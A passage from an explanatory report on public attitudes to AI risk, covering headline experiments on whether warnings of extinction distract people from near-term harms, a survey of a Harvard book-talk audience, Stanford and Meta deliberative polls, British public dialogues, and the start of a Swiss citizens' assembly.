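| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause near-term harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
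| Likelihood of near-term harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of near-term harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted the P-values upwards because, with that many tests, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

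The effects are modest. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to a quarter of the participants moving up one step and the rest not moving.

### Which harms worry people more, and whether catastrophe headlines change that

Hoes and Gilardi report two findings that journalists can easily confuse. The first is about levels of concern: participants were more worried about near-term harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. The second is about change: catastrophe headlines did not reduce concern about near-term harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, people might worry most about job loss and still become less worried about it after reading about extinction.

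The finding about levels comes from ratings of capability and likelihood, in which near-term harms scored higher. It is consistent with YouGov's spring 2026 survey, in which far more Americans were very concerned about deepfakes than about extinction. But the likelihood question covered only the next ten years. That limit favours harms that already exist and, as Elsey and Moss's poll showed, lowers the figures for extinction.

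More strangely, participants rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it occurred, about as high as that of the near-term harms. Hardly anyone can believe that biased software would matter as much as the end of humanity. Perhaps many people scored both so high that the scale had no room for the difference, or perhaps they did not picture the catastrophe in any detail. Either way, the ratings probably understate how much worse people would consider a catastrophe if they thought about it.

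In the February experiment, people who read headlines about catastrophe also rated AI as more capable of near-term harm, which suggests that the headlines did not distract them from such harm. The headlines may have made them warier of AI in general. The effect was smaller in June and could have been due to chance.

The May experiment fits poorly with the paper's title. Catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of near-term harms by 0.42 points out of ten, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The larger June experiment showed no such fall. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. The difference might not be pure luck, because half of May's participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement of each kind while those in June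 rated all of them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right and is more cautious than their title.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and treats the result as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. But it makes a fair point that Hoes is unlikely to have been biased towards a result that helps people who worry about extinction, since she announced the paper with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom".

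### From five headlines to months of news

Each participant read five headlines and answered questions in the same sitting. The experiments did not measure whether the effects fade within days or build up over months of similar stories.

Real news is also more mixed. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large study of global coverage that found most AI headlines were neutral in tone, with more negative than positive ones among the rest. Few readers would see five warnings of catastrophe in a row, so the experiments probably gave people a stronger dose than a day's news would, but a far weaker one than a year's.

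A subtler problem is that by February 2024 the control group had already been exposed to more than a year of public argument about AI, including the CAIS statement on extinction and the coverage that followed. If that coverage had already drawn people's attention away from near-term harms, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of a few more headlines on people who have probably seen some already.

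The catastrophe headlines also didn't replace other headlines, since the control group saw none. A newspaper has limited space, so an article on extinction may leave no room for one on biased hiring software. To study that effect, one would compare the people who read about catastrophe with the people who read about near-term harms. Even then, the experimenter would have decided what was left out, whereas in reality editors decide.

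*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the institutional claim largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. This is useful evidence against the strongest version of the claim, in which attention to one subject displaces attention to the other, but weaker evidence against a milder version. Interest in AI of every kind surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so attention to bias could have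 grown less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Nobody can observe 2023 without that talk, so a convincing test would probably need to follow particular budgets or parliamentary hours.

### A book talk at Harvard

Headlines contain very little argument. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University heard the case at more length from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

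In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at the start and end of the event. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. The analysis covers the 89 people whose two sets of answers could be paired. Half of them worked outside academia, 13 were retired, and only four were undergraduates.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer was 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% afterwards. The median can exaggerate a change in opinion, because the ranges are wide and a few people crossing a boundary can shift it by a whole range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. After the talk,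 29 people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one, and 54 did not change.

Average confidence in these estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so there was little room for agreement to rise. It reached 96% after the talk, while the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

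Prior familiarity with the subject made a large difference to how much people moved.

| Prior familiarity | People | Higher estimate | Same | Lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

People with little familiarity also gained the most confidence, 0.80 of a point on average. All groups had started with similar estimates of the risk, but after an hour the newcomers thought a catastrophe was more likely than the self-described experts did.

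Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to appreciate Kestin's counterarguments, but only two experts changed their answers. A simpler explanation is that people who already knew the arguments heard little that was new. The evidence about newcomers is stronger, because nine of the 15 changed their answers and all nine raised them. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the probability of all nine rising would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512.

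### Who came to the talk, and what a control group would have added

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise, but the survey doesn't show whether Soares's arguments caused it. The news is also an unlikely cause, because the event lasted only about an hour. Social pressure is more plausible, since people who had just heard a speaker warn of extinction, in a room full of others who had come to hear him, may have felt that they were expected to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that anonymity reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Some people might also have revised their answers simply because they had been thinking about the question for an hour.

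A control group would help to separate these causes. Organisers could send a random half of the audience to hear a confident sceptic instead. If that half moved down as far as the other half moved up, organisers could conclude that people were following the speaker. If both halves moved up, thinking about the subject might be enough to cause the change.

Self-selection is a separate problem that a control group drawn from the same audience would not solve. People who attend an evening talk with that title are unusual. Kestin and Soares use two earlier surveys as benchmarks, in which 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement on global priority, far below the audience's 93%. Most people who consider the idea absurd presumably stayed at home, so the survey is almost no guide to how they would respond. Dropout may also have affected the results,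 since forty people answered only the first survey and some of them may have left because they were unconvinced.

The study also has smaller weaknesses. Respondents described their prior familiarity only after the event, which may have made some feel they had known less than they thought. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, although the paper discusses its limits openly. The second survey came straight after the discussion, so it did not measure what the audience believed a month later.

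### How a deliberative poll works in practice

Deliberative polls are meant to fix several of these problems by using a random sample, balanced briefing and a control group. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has run several on AI. The fullest account, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), covers a forum that the lab held with Meta, the owner of Facebook, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in October 2023.

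The polling company YouGov began with a baseline survey of 16,344 adults across the four countries. It asked everyone whether they would like to join a series of online discussions, and 5,476 said yes. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people to the forum and put the other 1,502 in a control group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, describes this assignment as random.

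Participants received briefing materials that an advisory committee had checked. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. Over the weekend of 28 and 29 October, participants met in small video groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had stayed silent, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the proposals. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for experts, who answered them in plenary sessions.

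Afterwards, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group answered a second survey. The control group received no intervention between the two surveys.

Chang and colleagues are optimistic in saying that the weighted results can be generalised to each country's population. YouGov's panel members are volunteers, and only 9.4% of those in the baseline survey attended the forum. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so people interested in the technology were probably more willing to come. Weighting by age, sex and education doesn't correct for that. Still, the sample is much broader than the audience for a book talk.

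### Subtracting the control group's change

It is easiest to see why a control group is useful by looking at a single proposal, such as the one that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service even if that person has not been told. Higher scores mean more support.

American participants gave it an average of 5.11 before the forum and 4.15 after it, a fall of 0.96. Without a control group, one would credit the whole fall to the discussions. But the American control group also cooled on the idea, from 5.14 to 4.77, a fall of 0.37. The estimated effect of the forum is the participants' change minus the control group's change:

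(4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

So well over a third of the fall might have happened anyway. Both groups may have seen a news story about privacy, or the first survey may have made people think. Statisticians call this method difference in differences.

Subtracting the control group's change sometimes removes most of the apparent effect. German participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without informing the user fell by 0.69 points, a change that would very rarely arise by chance. But support in the control group also fell, by 0.50 points, and the remaining difference of 0.19 is small enough to be due to chance.

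Subtracting the control group's change can also enlarge an effect. Germany's biggest result was a shift of 1.01 points towards having chatbots rely on sources from the user's national organisations. Participants' support rose by only 0.48 points, while the control group's fell by 0.53. It would be odd to attribute the whole shift to what participants learned over the weekend.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the forum. Random assignment would normally justify this, but only about 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed its second survey. The groups that remained were not always alike. Before the forum, German participants rated the use of people's online activity to personalise chatbots at 4.04, compared with 4.98 in the control group. Subtraction removes a constant gap like this, but keener people might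 also have changed their minds faster without any forum.

### Which opinions moved

In Stanford's comparison of 36 items across four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, while about seven would be expected by chance. Spain had 11, Germany eight, Brazil seven and the United States four. Chance alone might produce two in each country.

Opinion changed most on the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge. In Brazil, support for this fell by 1.15 points more among participants than in the control group. In Spain, support for using past conversations when users know about it and can see and delete their history rose by 0.99 points. Participants seem to have distinguished personalisation, which many liked, from secrecy, which they increasingly rejected.

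The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Stanford compared participants with the control group on the proposals but not on these general attitudes, so it is unclear how much of the rise the forum caused. More participants had also tried a chatbot by the end, and using one might have improved their opinion as much as the discussions did.

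Another forum, in October 2024, moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The control group had 1,033 people, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Participants discussed nineteen proposals. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers their habits, and that fewer of them found proactive agents intrusive after the discussions.

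By November 2025 the forum had grown to include six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in India and the United States considered what agents should be allowed to do. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it.

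### What was on the agenda

None of the 38 proposals in 2023 concerned a long-range risk, although the forum took place only five months after the CAIS statement made extinction a prominent public issue. The proposals covered matters such as whether a chatbot should tell people it is a chatbot, which sources it should use, whether it should be allowed to be offensive, and whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with it. The survey's general statements about AI covered job efficiency, errors, privacy, bias, fake news, loneliness, creativity and students' critical thinking.

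The later forums also had near-term agendas, as the table shows.

| Forum | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave |
| Meta, October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How agents should personalise their help and interact with users |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Rules for software that makes decisions about people |
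| Six companies, November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Where agents are useful and what safeguards they need |

Meta selected the countries in 2023, and the questions concerned products it was developing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, which is close to market research. Meta writes on its page about the 2024 forum that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon and will be deeply empowering, but the guiding questions were about personalisation and interaction, and did not cover whether people wanted superintelligence or who should control it.

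The poll of October 2025 also had a near-term agenda, although it was not a company's consultation on its own products. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll examined proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions, with sessions on work, health care, housing and consumer rights. Organisers of deliberative polls generally look for decisions that somebody is about to make, and a state law or a product setting fits that description better than the possible loss of human control.

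The proposal to have users approve an agent's actions comes closest to addressing a long-term concern, because an agent that must ask permission is easier to stop. But the participants were considering payments and medical tasks, so their answers can't show whether they would want the same rule for a system that could resist it.

The narrow agenda also affects later research. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses four of Stanford's American deliberative polls, including the 2023 forum, as a standard for judging how chatbots influence users' views. The polls cover democratic reform, climate and energy, and how people and AI interact. Researchers could use them to check whether a chatbot moves opinion on data privacy the way a weekend of discussion does, but they can't use them to do the same for opinion on extinction.

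Stanford could use much the same procedure to hold a deliberative poll on the loss of human control, with the broad sample and control group that the Harvard survey lacked. The hard part would be balancing the briefing, since the Harvard newcomers' response suggests that the people who know least about the subject may be the most affected by how organisers present it.

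## The People's Panel on AI and other British public dialogues

Stanford's forums had near-term agendas, so they could not show whether members of the public would bring up catastrophe unprompted. A small British panel came closer to testing this. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* describes the summit's scope as the safety risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. That week, Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for the public to have more say over data and AI, brought the panel of ordinary people to London to follow the debate and respond to it.

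### Recruiting the panel

Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* explains that the idea for the panel came from a podcast episode on citizens' juries and the Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a ballot measure and reports its findings to other voters. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder. Other supporters included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public.

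The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for citizens' panels, advertised the panel to a list of people who had signed up to hear about such opportunities. More than 490 expressed an interest (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*), and the foundation drew a stratified random sample of 12. They were aged 22 to 70, were split evenly by gender, and came from towns and rural areas across England. The foundation also balanced the sample by experience of AI, from people who could confidently explain it to people who had barely thought about it.

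Eleven people took part. Tennison and Davies's *Let's give people power over AI* mentions retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners among them. The balance by experience is a strength that quotas for age and gender alone would not have provided. The opt-in list is a weakness, since people who volunteer for such lists are probably more interested in public affairs than those who would receive a letter at a random address. Even if the eleven had been a perfectly random sample, a vote among them would have had a margin of error of almost 30 points, so the topics they chose to discuss are more informative than a vote would have been.

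### Four days beside the summit

Members first met on Zoom on 25 October, for two hours. When asked which AI issues were already on their minds, they mentioned health care, social media algorithms, manipulated information, reliance on AI, jobs, and safety, including how safe AI is and whether it could get into the wrong hands. These answers are the best evidence of the concerns members brought with them, because they had not yet heard any of the week's speakers. The worry about misuse could refer to fraud or to building a weapon. When each member was asked for one word to describe their feelings about AI, the answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation" as well as "curious" and "potential".

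From 31 October to 3 November, the panel's members watched the summit by video and went to sessions of the AI Fringe, a programme of events that the consultancy Milltown Partners ran alongside it. Facilitators from the research agency Hopkins Van Mil led discussions between sessions.

On the first day members discussed AI they already lived with, such as smart speakers, facial recognition and food delivery apps. They then heard Nick Clegg of Meta and the journalist Madhumita Murgia, followed by a panel on why a conversation about AI safety was needed. The second day included practice with ChatGPT, talks with scientists, and a session on public involvement in AI. On the third day they heard about AI and work, watched a recording of the summit's working groups reporting their conclusions, questioned four specialists about who should govern AI, and attended a session on protecting democratic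 institutions. On the last day they had the morning to agree on recommendations, which they presented at half past one.

Panel members were therefore surrounded by discussion of frontier AI, but they did not necessarily hear the case for long-range risk. None of the speakers named in the panel's bulletins is known mainly for warning that AI may escape human control. Members could have picked up the argument from the summit recording or from conversations at the Fringe, but probably in less detail than Soares's audience at Harvard did.

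### Starting from the kind of society people want

During the session on public involvement, panel members asked from the floor whether the discussion was the wrong way round. They thought it should start with what is good for society and only then turn to technology. That evening, they wrote their own starting questions, as Davies (2023) describes in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*. They asked where people want to live, how they want to work and travel, how to deliver better education, health and happiness, how to respond to climate change, and how to collaborate globally.

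Safety in this approach means more than preventing a model from malfunctioning. Members who had heard about AI in the creative industries asked whether faster scriptwriting was worth having if writers lost their jobs or their room for creativity. Those harms could occur even if the scriptwriting tool were perfectly reliable. The approach also lets people with no technical knowledge contribute as equals, because they know how they want to live.

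However, it gives catastrophe no obvious place. A group that asks how people want to travel will get to driverless cars long before systems that resist being switched off. Members could have added a question about who should stay in charge, and they came close when they began to ask who owns and controls AI, but Davies presents this as a contrast between public and private ownership. An exercise on the third day had a similar limit. Members wrote postcards from 2028 on the assumption that AI was going well, so they had no reason to describe a disaster. They wrote about better schools, cancer research, higher crop yields and protection from harmful websites, although one group did hope that, thanks to good education about AI, the future would no longer be frightening.

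Using ChatGPT also affected how members saw the danger. When someone asked who the prime minister was, the chatbot answered that as of January 2022 it was Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year before the session. Several members were surprised that it lacked up-to-date information. Tennison and Davies report that members were mainly fearful at the start and became more hopeful as they learned what current systems could not do.

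That is a sensible reaction to a tool people might use at work. But an out-of-date chatbot is a much weaker reason to feel reassured about long-term risk, which concerns systems more capable than today's, and chatbots that search the web have since overcome this limit. The newcomers at Harvard became more worried after an hour with a speaker who warned of extinction, whereas the panel became less worried after a morning with the chatbot. Neither event had a control group, but the most likely explanation is that people with little prior knowledge respond strongly to whatever organisers show them first.

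### The seven recommendations

The panel presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists without vote counts:

1. A global governing body for AI that includes citizens, impartial experts and governments, with a role for poorer countries.
2. A British system of governance in which citizens make decisions with government, on evidence from scientists, industry and others.
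3. A campaign to raise awareness of AI throughout society, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. Training and support for people whose work changes, perhaps through a fund that employers pay into.
5. A continuing national conversation on AI, with the panel kept in being.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI balances and enhances human needs.
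7. Transparency from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, which companies would open when something goes wrong.

None of these mentions extinction or the loss of human control. The third and fourth concern near-term harms, and most of the others concern who decides. But someone afraid of losing control of AI might also ask for a global body or a flight recorder, so it's possible that some members had a catastrophe in mind.

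The clearest reference to long-range risk came on the same morning, when members reviewed the week's events. They were glad that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the summit, recognised the importance of AI safety, and they liked the comparisons with safety in nuclear power and aviation. They had wanted to hear more about several other subjects, including climate change, the power of technologists, the current harms of social media, and practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The wording of the last item describes a catastrophe, so it counts as a long-range concern even under the cautious rule for ambiguous items, but it did not become a recommendation.

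The way the panel was run explains its emphasis on public involvement more simply than the members' own convictions do. According to Tennison and Davies, one of the panel's set tasks was to imagine how people might take part in decisions about AI. Members also attended a session on the subject, and the day before they wrote their recommendations they heard Marietje Schaake, a Stanford researcher who had spoken at the summit about calls to include randomly chosen citizens in AI advisory bodies. The eleven members had also just spent a week being listened to, which would naturally make them think well of public involvement. They may be right, but their recommendation is weak evidence that the wider public would rank it near the top of its priorities for AI.

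### What the evaluator saw, and what changed afterwards

An independent evaluator followed the panel, collected feedback through an anonymous survey, and helped the organisers adjust as they went. On the third day, the evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and credited the team and the panel with the energy and flexibility to make it work (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4*, 2023). Members had not yet written any recommendations, so this comment covers only how the process ran.

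The organisers assembled the panel in six weeks and found that, after about six hours of discussion, its members could give informed views on AI governance. They concluded that public deliberation can keep up with the technology. The exercise does show that a panel can be ready in time for a summit, which is useful because governments often say that consultation takes too long. It is harder to say whether the views were well informed, because the organisers were judging their own event.

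The timetable was tight in places. Members spent their first morning in London travelling, and they reviewed the summit, agreed on seven recommendations and prepared a presentation in a single morning at the end. This may be why the proposals have few details. The panel did not specify the size of the training fund, the powers of the global body, or what it would give up to have either, so the proposals are like poll answers that express support for a policy without stating trade-offs.

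Connected by Data has kept a record of the panel's influence, most of which it describes as "ripples". In December 2023, members opened a conference on digital ethics held by techUK, the technology industry's trade association, whose deputy chief executive had praised their recommendations. Three members discussed AI with more than 40 representatives of 11 companies in finance, health care and utilities. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) notes that the environmental charity Global Action Plan mentioned the panel in an account of its own event. According to Connected by Data (2024), speakers at a meeting in March 2024 agreed that the panel was still affecting policy discussions, though all of them were panel members, organisers or advisers.

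The panel's most traceable effect was on research. Public Voices in AI, a project of several British universities and institutes in 2024 and 2025, worked with the panel, which partly fulfilled its members' wish to continue. Panel members advised on how to publicise a review of evidence about public attitudes, and the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* credits them with the decision to publish the findings as an online comic. These results are modest and include no change in law or government policy. The government had not commissioned the panel, so no minister had to respond to it.

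In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2*, Davies (2023) complained that the government's engagement before the summit included few if any direct discussions with the public, yet in its summary the government worried that public scepticism and fear were slowing the adoption of AI. He thought the summary implied that the remedy was a publicity campaign. The panel's discussions suggested otherwise to him, because learning about a technology might make people trust some uses more and others less.

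### Forty people and four public services

Ten months later, Hopkins Van Mil ran a public dialogue with a much narrower agenda. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports on two day-long workshops in September 2024, with 21 people in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, commissioned the workshops with the Kavli Centre to inform its advice on the new Labour government's plans. A recruitment firm chose participants who broadly reflected the population and varied in their knowledge of AI and their hopes for it. Each participant received £180.

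Participants watched short introductory videos at home, and on arrival they each gave one hope and one concern about AI in general. They then joined tables on health, education, crime and policing, or energy and climate. Each table had a list of current problems drawn from the Labour manifesto and think-tank papers, and participants could add to it. Everyone chose one or two problems to discuss, with an AI specialist present, and moved to a different subject after lunch. The day ended with a discussion of what must happen for AI to benefit the public.

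Participants mainly wanted AI to take over paperwork, so that nurses, teachers and police officers could spend more time with people. They often used the word "co-pilot" to mean that AI could look for signs of cancer on a scan, for example, but a human should make the decision and answer for it. They wanted alternatives for people who don't use digital tools, and protection against biased data. In policing they feared biased facial recognition, and in energy they feared that AI would use more electricity than it saved. They also wanted independent regulators that include members of the public, and legal limits on the influence of technology companies over public services.

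Catastrophe does not appear among these main findings. Many participants spontaneously mentioned job losses in the opening discussions, but Harris and colleagues observe that the focus on overworked public services then moved the conversation away from jobs. After that, participants expressed the worry only indirectly, by insisting that AI should help staff and not replace them. If a subject as common as unemployment can fade within a few hours because the discussion is focused on something else, a remote and unfamiliar subject like catastrophe is very unlikely to reach the main findings.

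Participants did raise one long-term concern. They found it easy to imagine humanity becoming too reliant on AI and losing its social connections, contact with nature and creative skills. One participant in Liverpool joked that people might "devolve instead of evolve" over the generations. This fear of slow decline through convenience does not meet the definition of long-range risk used here, because it does not involve a machine escaping control. But it suggests that people will think far ahead in a discussion of ordinary services if they can connect the future to something they know, such as a child in front of a screen.

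### Asking communities about the public good

For *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025), a study within Public Voices in AI, the Ada Lovelace Institute tried to reach people whom AI research usually overlooks. In 2024 it worked with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton (in south London) and Southampton. Community researchers who knew each place and were known to local people provided the settings for the discussions and helped interpret what people said. O'Keeffe believes *Making good* is the first study of how place and community affect people's expectations of AI.

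The discussions centred on what "public good" means and how AI relates to it. Participants with different backgrounds and politics agreed on fairness, social connection, and services that let people lead purposeful lives. They accepted that AI matters to the economy but considered growth only one part of the public good, and they doubted that any programme that relies on AI for technical solutions to social problems would achieve it. They also wanted more local control over how AI enters their lives. Police use of facial recognition and AI in social care were among the subjects that provoked strong or divided feelings.

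The institute's researchers summarised the findings as four expectations, which they developed with participants at a final workshop in March 2025. AI should be fair and centred on people, care for human and community needs, advance humanity's needs with children and future generations in mind, and be used only where necessary and effective. The mention of future generations shows that participants were thinking beyond the next few years. But asking about the public good invites people to describe a good society, and most will assume that society will survive. O'Keeffe's introduction mentions existential risk only as part of the story technology companies tell about an AI revolution.

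These priorities are close to the People's Panel's, but the similarity is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be, because the same few organisations ran or supported all three exercises. Hopkins Van Mil facilitated both the panel and the Cambridge dialogue, the Kavli Centre supported both, and the Ada Lovelace Institute supported the panel before carrying out *Making good*. Organisations that work mostly on fairness, accountability and public voice will tend to frame their questions around those concerns, even when they report the answers scrupulously.

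| Exercise | Participants | Agenda | Main priorities | Long-range risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, 2023 | 11 from across England, four days | Response to the AI Safety Summit and Fringe | Public role in governance, training, transparency | In the review of the week, not in the recommendations |
| Cambridge dialogue, 2024 | 40 in Liverpool and Cambridge, one day each | AI in four areas of public services | Less paperwork, human decisions, independent regulators | Not among the main findings |
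| *Making good*, 2024–25 | 47 in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton | The public good and AI | Fairness, care, local control, future generations | Not among the four expectations |

### How much an agenda can hide

Silence about a risk is good evidence of low concern only if concerned people would probably have mentioned it. Suppose that a group which takes extinction from AI seriously has an 80% chance of raising it in a discussion alongside a safety summit and a 10% chance in a workshop on public services, and that a group which doesn't take it seriously never raises it. An observer who thinks the two kinds of group equally likely starts with a 50% estimate that the group takes extinction seriously. If nobody mentions it alongside the summit, she should lower that estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. If nobody mentions it in the workshop, she should lower it only to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or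 about 47%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar contrast. The Cambridge dialogue and *Making good* therefore provide almost no evidence about whether their participants fear a catastrophe.

Some people would prefer to keep such risks off public agendas. After the events of November 2023, the AI Fringe published a report with a chapter of industry views, which acknowledges that existential risks deserve consideration but places them outside the general public's sphere of influence. It advises the government to concentrate on the present-day effects that people notice, while making provision for existential risks. Ordinary people can do little about the design of a frontier model or about nuclear weapons, but governments still have to answer to them for nuclear policy. If organisers followed the chapter's advice and then reported that the public had not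 mentioned extinction, that finding would reflect the organisers' choice of questions.

The People's Panel is harder to interpret because its members did hear about the subject. They attended a session on AI safety on the first day, saw the summit's conclusions on the third, and were free to recommend whatever they liked. They may have considered the subject and judged near-term governance more important, since they chose to turn the discussion towards everyday life even though the summit's focus was elsewhere. They may also have felt that governments were already dealing with catastrophic risks, since they welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, and used their seven recommendations for what seemed to be missing.

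The other reading is that panel members had too little time or information to assess the technical argument. They had four days to cover work, schools, elections, climate, data and the creative industries as well as frontier AI. Their practical lesson about AI was on the limits of a 2023 chatbot. They also said the week had lacked enough on safety systems against mass destruction, and they would be unlikely to ask for more on this if they had already considered the matter and dismissed it.

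That request doesn't settle the question, because members also asked to hear more about the harms of social media, and those harms did make it into the recommendations. But everyone on the panel had years of experience with social media, whereas they depended entirely on the speakers for information about weapons of mass destruction. A lack of information would therefore hold back a recommendation on catastrophe far more than one on screen addiction. The second reading seems somewhat more likely, although with eleven people and no ranking of the risks, nobody can be confident of either.

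## The Swiss citizens' assembly of 2025, and what an assembly can decide

Participants in the British dialogues may have said little about catastrophe because it did not worry them, or because they were busy discussing something else. An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 offers a better chance of distinguishing between these explanations. Its organisers first surveyed the region about AI, including the danger of uncontrollable systems, and then chose 40 respondents to spend four days writing proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the results of both stages. The AI Center, part of the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, ran the project with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such assemblies, designed the process.

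### From 7,000 letters to 40 citizens

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over, balanced by sex and age. Each person received a letter inviting them to fill in a short online questionnaire and say whether they would join the assembly. About 10% (734 people) replied, and 177 of them were willing and free to attend all four days.

The organisers blame the low response partly on short deadlines and the subject, which may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI. With 734 random respondents, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points, but the error from nine in ten people not replying could easily be larger.

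The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then chose 40 participants from the 177 volunteers by weighted lottery. Each volunteer's chance of selection depended on how far people like them were over- or under-represented among the volunteers. When someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement from the remaining volunteers in the same way.

The weighting corrected some of the bias that comes from asking people to give up two weekends. Graduates made up 44% of all respondents, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. People who placed themselves clearly on the political right made up 11% of respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of the group, although that 8% was only three people. The participants were also unusually active citizens who voted regularly in referendums.

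The organisers did not consider opinions about AI when selecting participants, although every volunteer had just answered a questionnaire on the subject. The 40 participants may therefore have been more or less worried about AI than the 734. The organisers could have settled this by publishing the participants' combined survey answers.

### Four days of work

On Saturday 1 November, participants agreed on rules for discussion and heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center. He covered its history, how it works, open models, Swiss projects, and the data, computing power and energy that AI requires. Two members of the Swiss parliament, Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, then discussed regulation, data security and digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on. Participants also began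 work on the preamble to their report.

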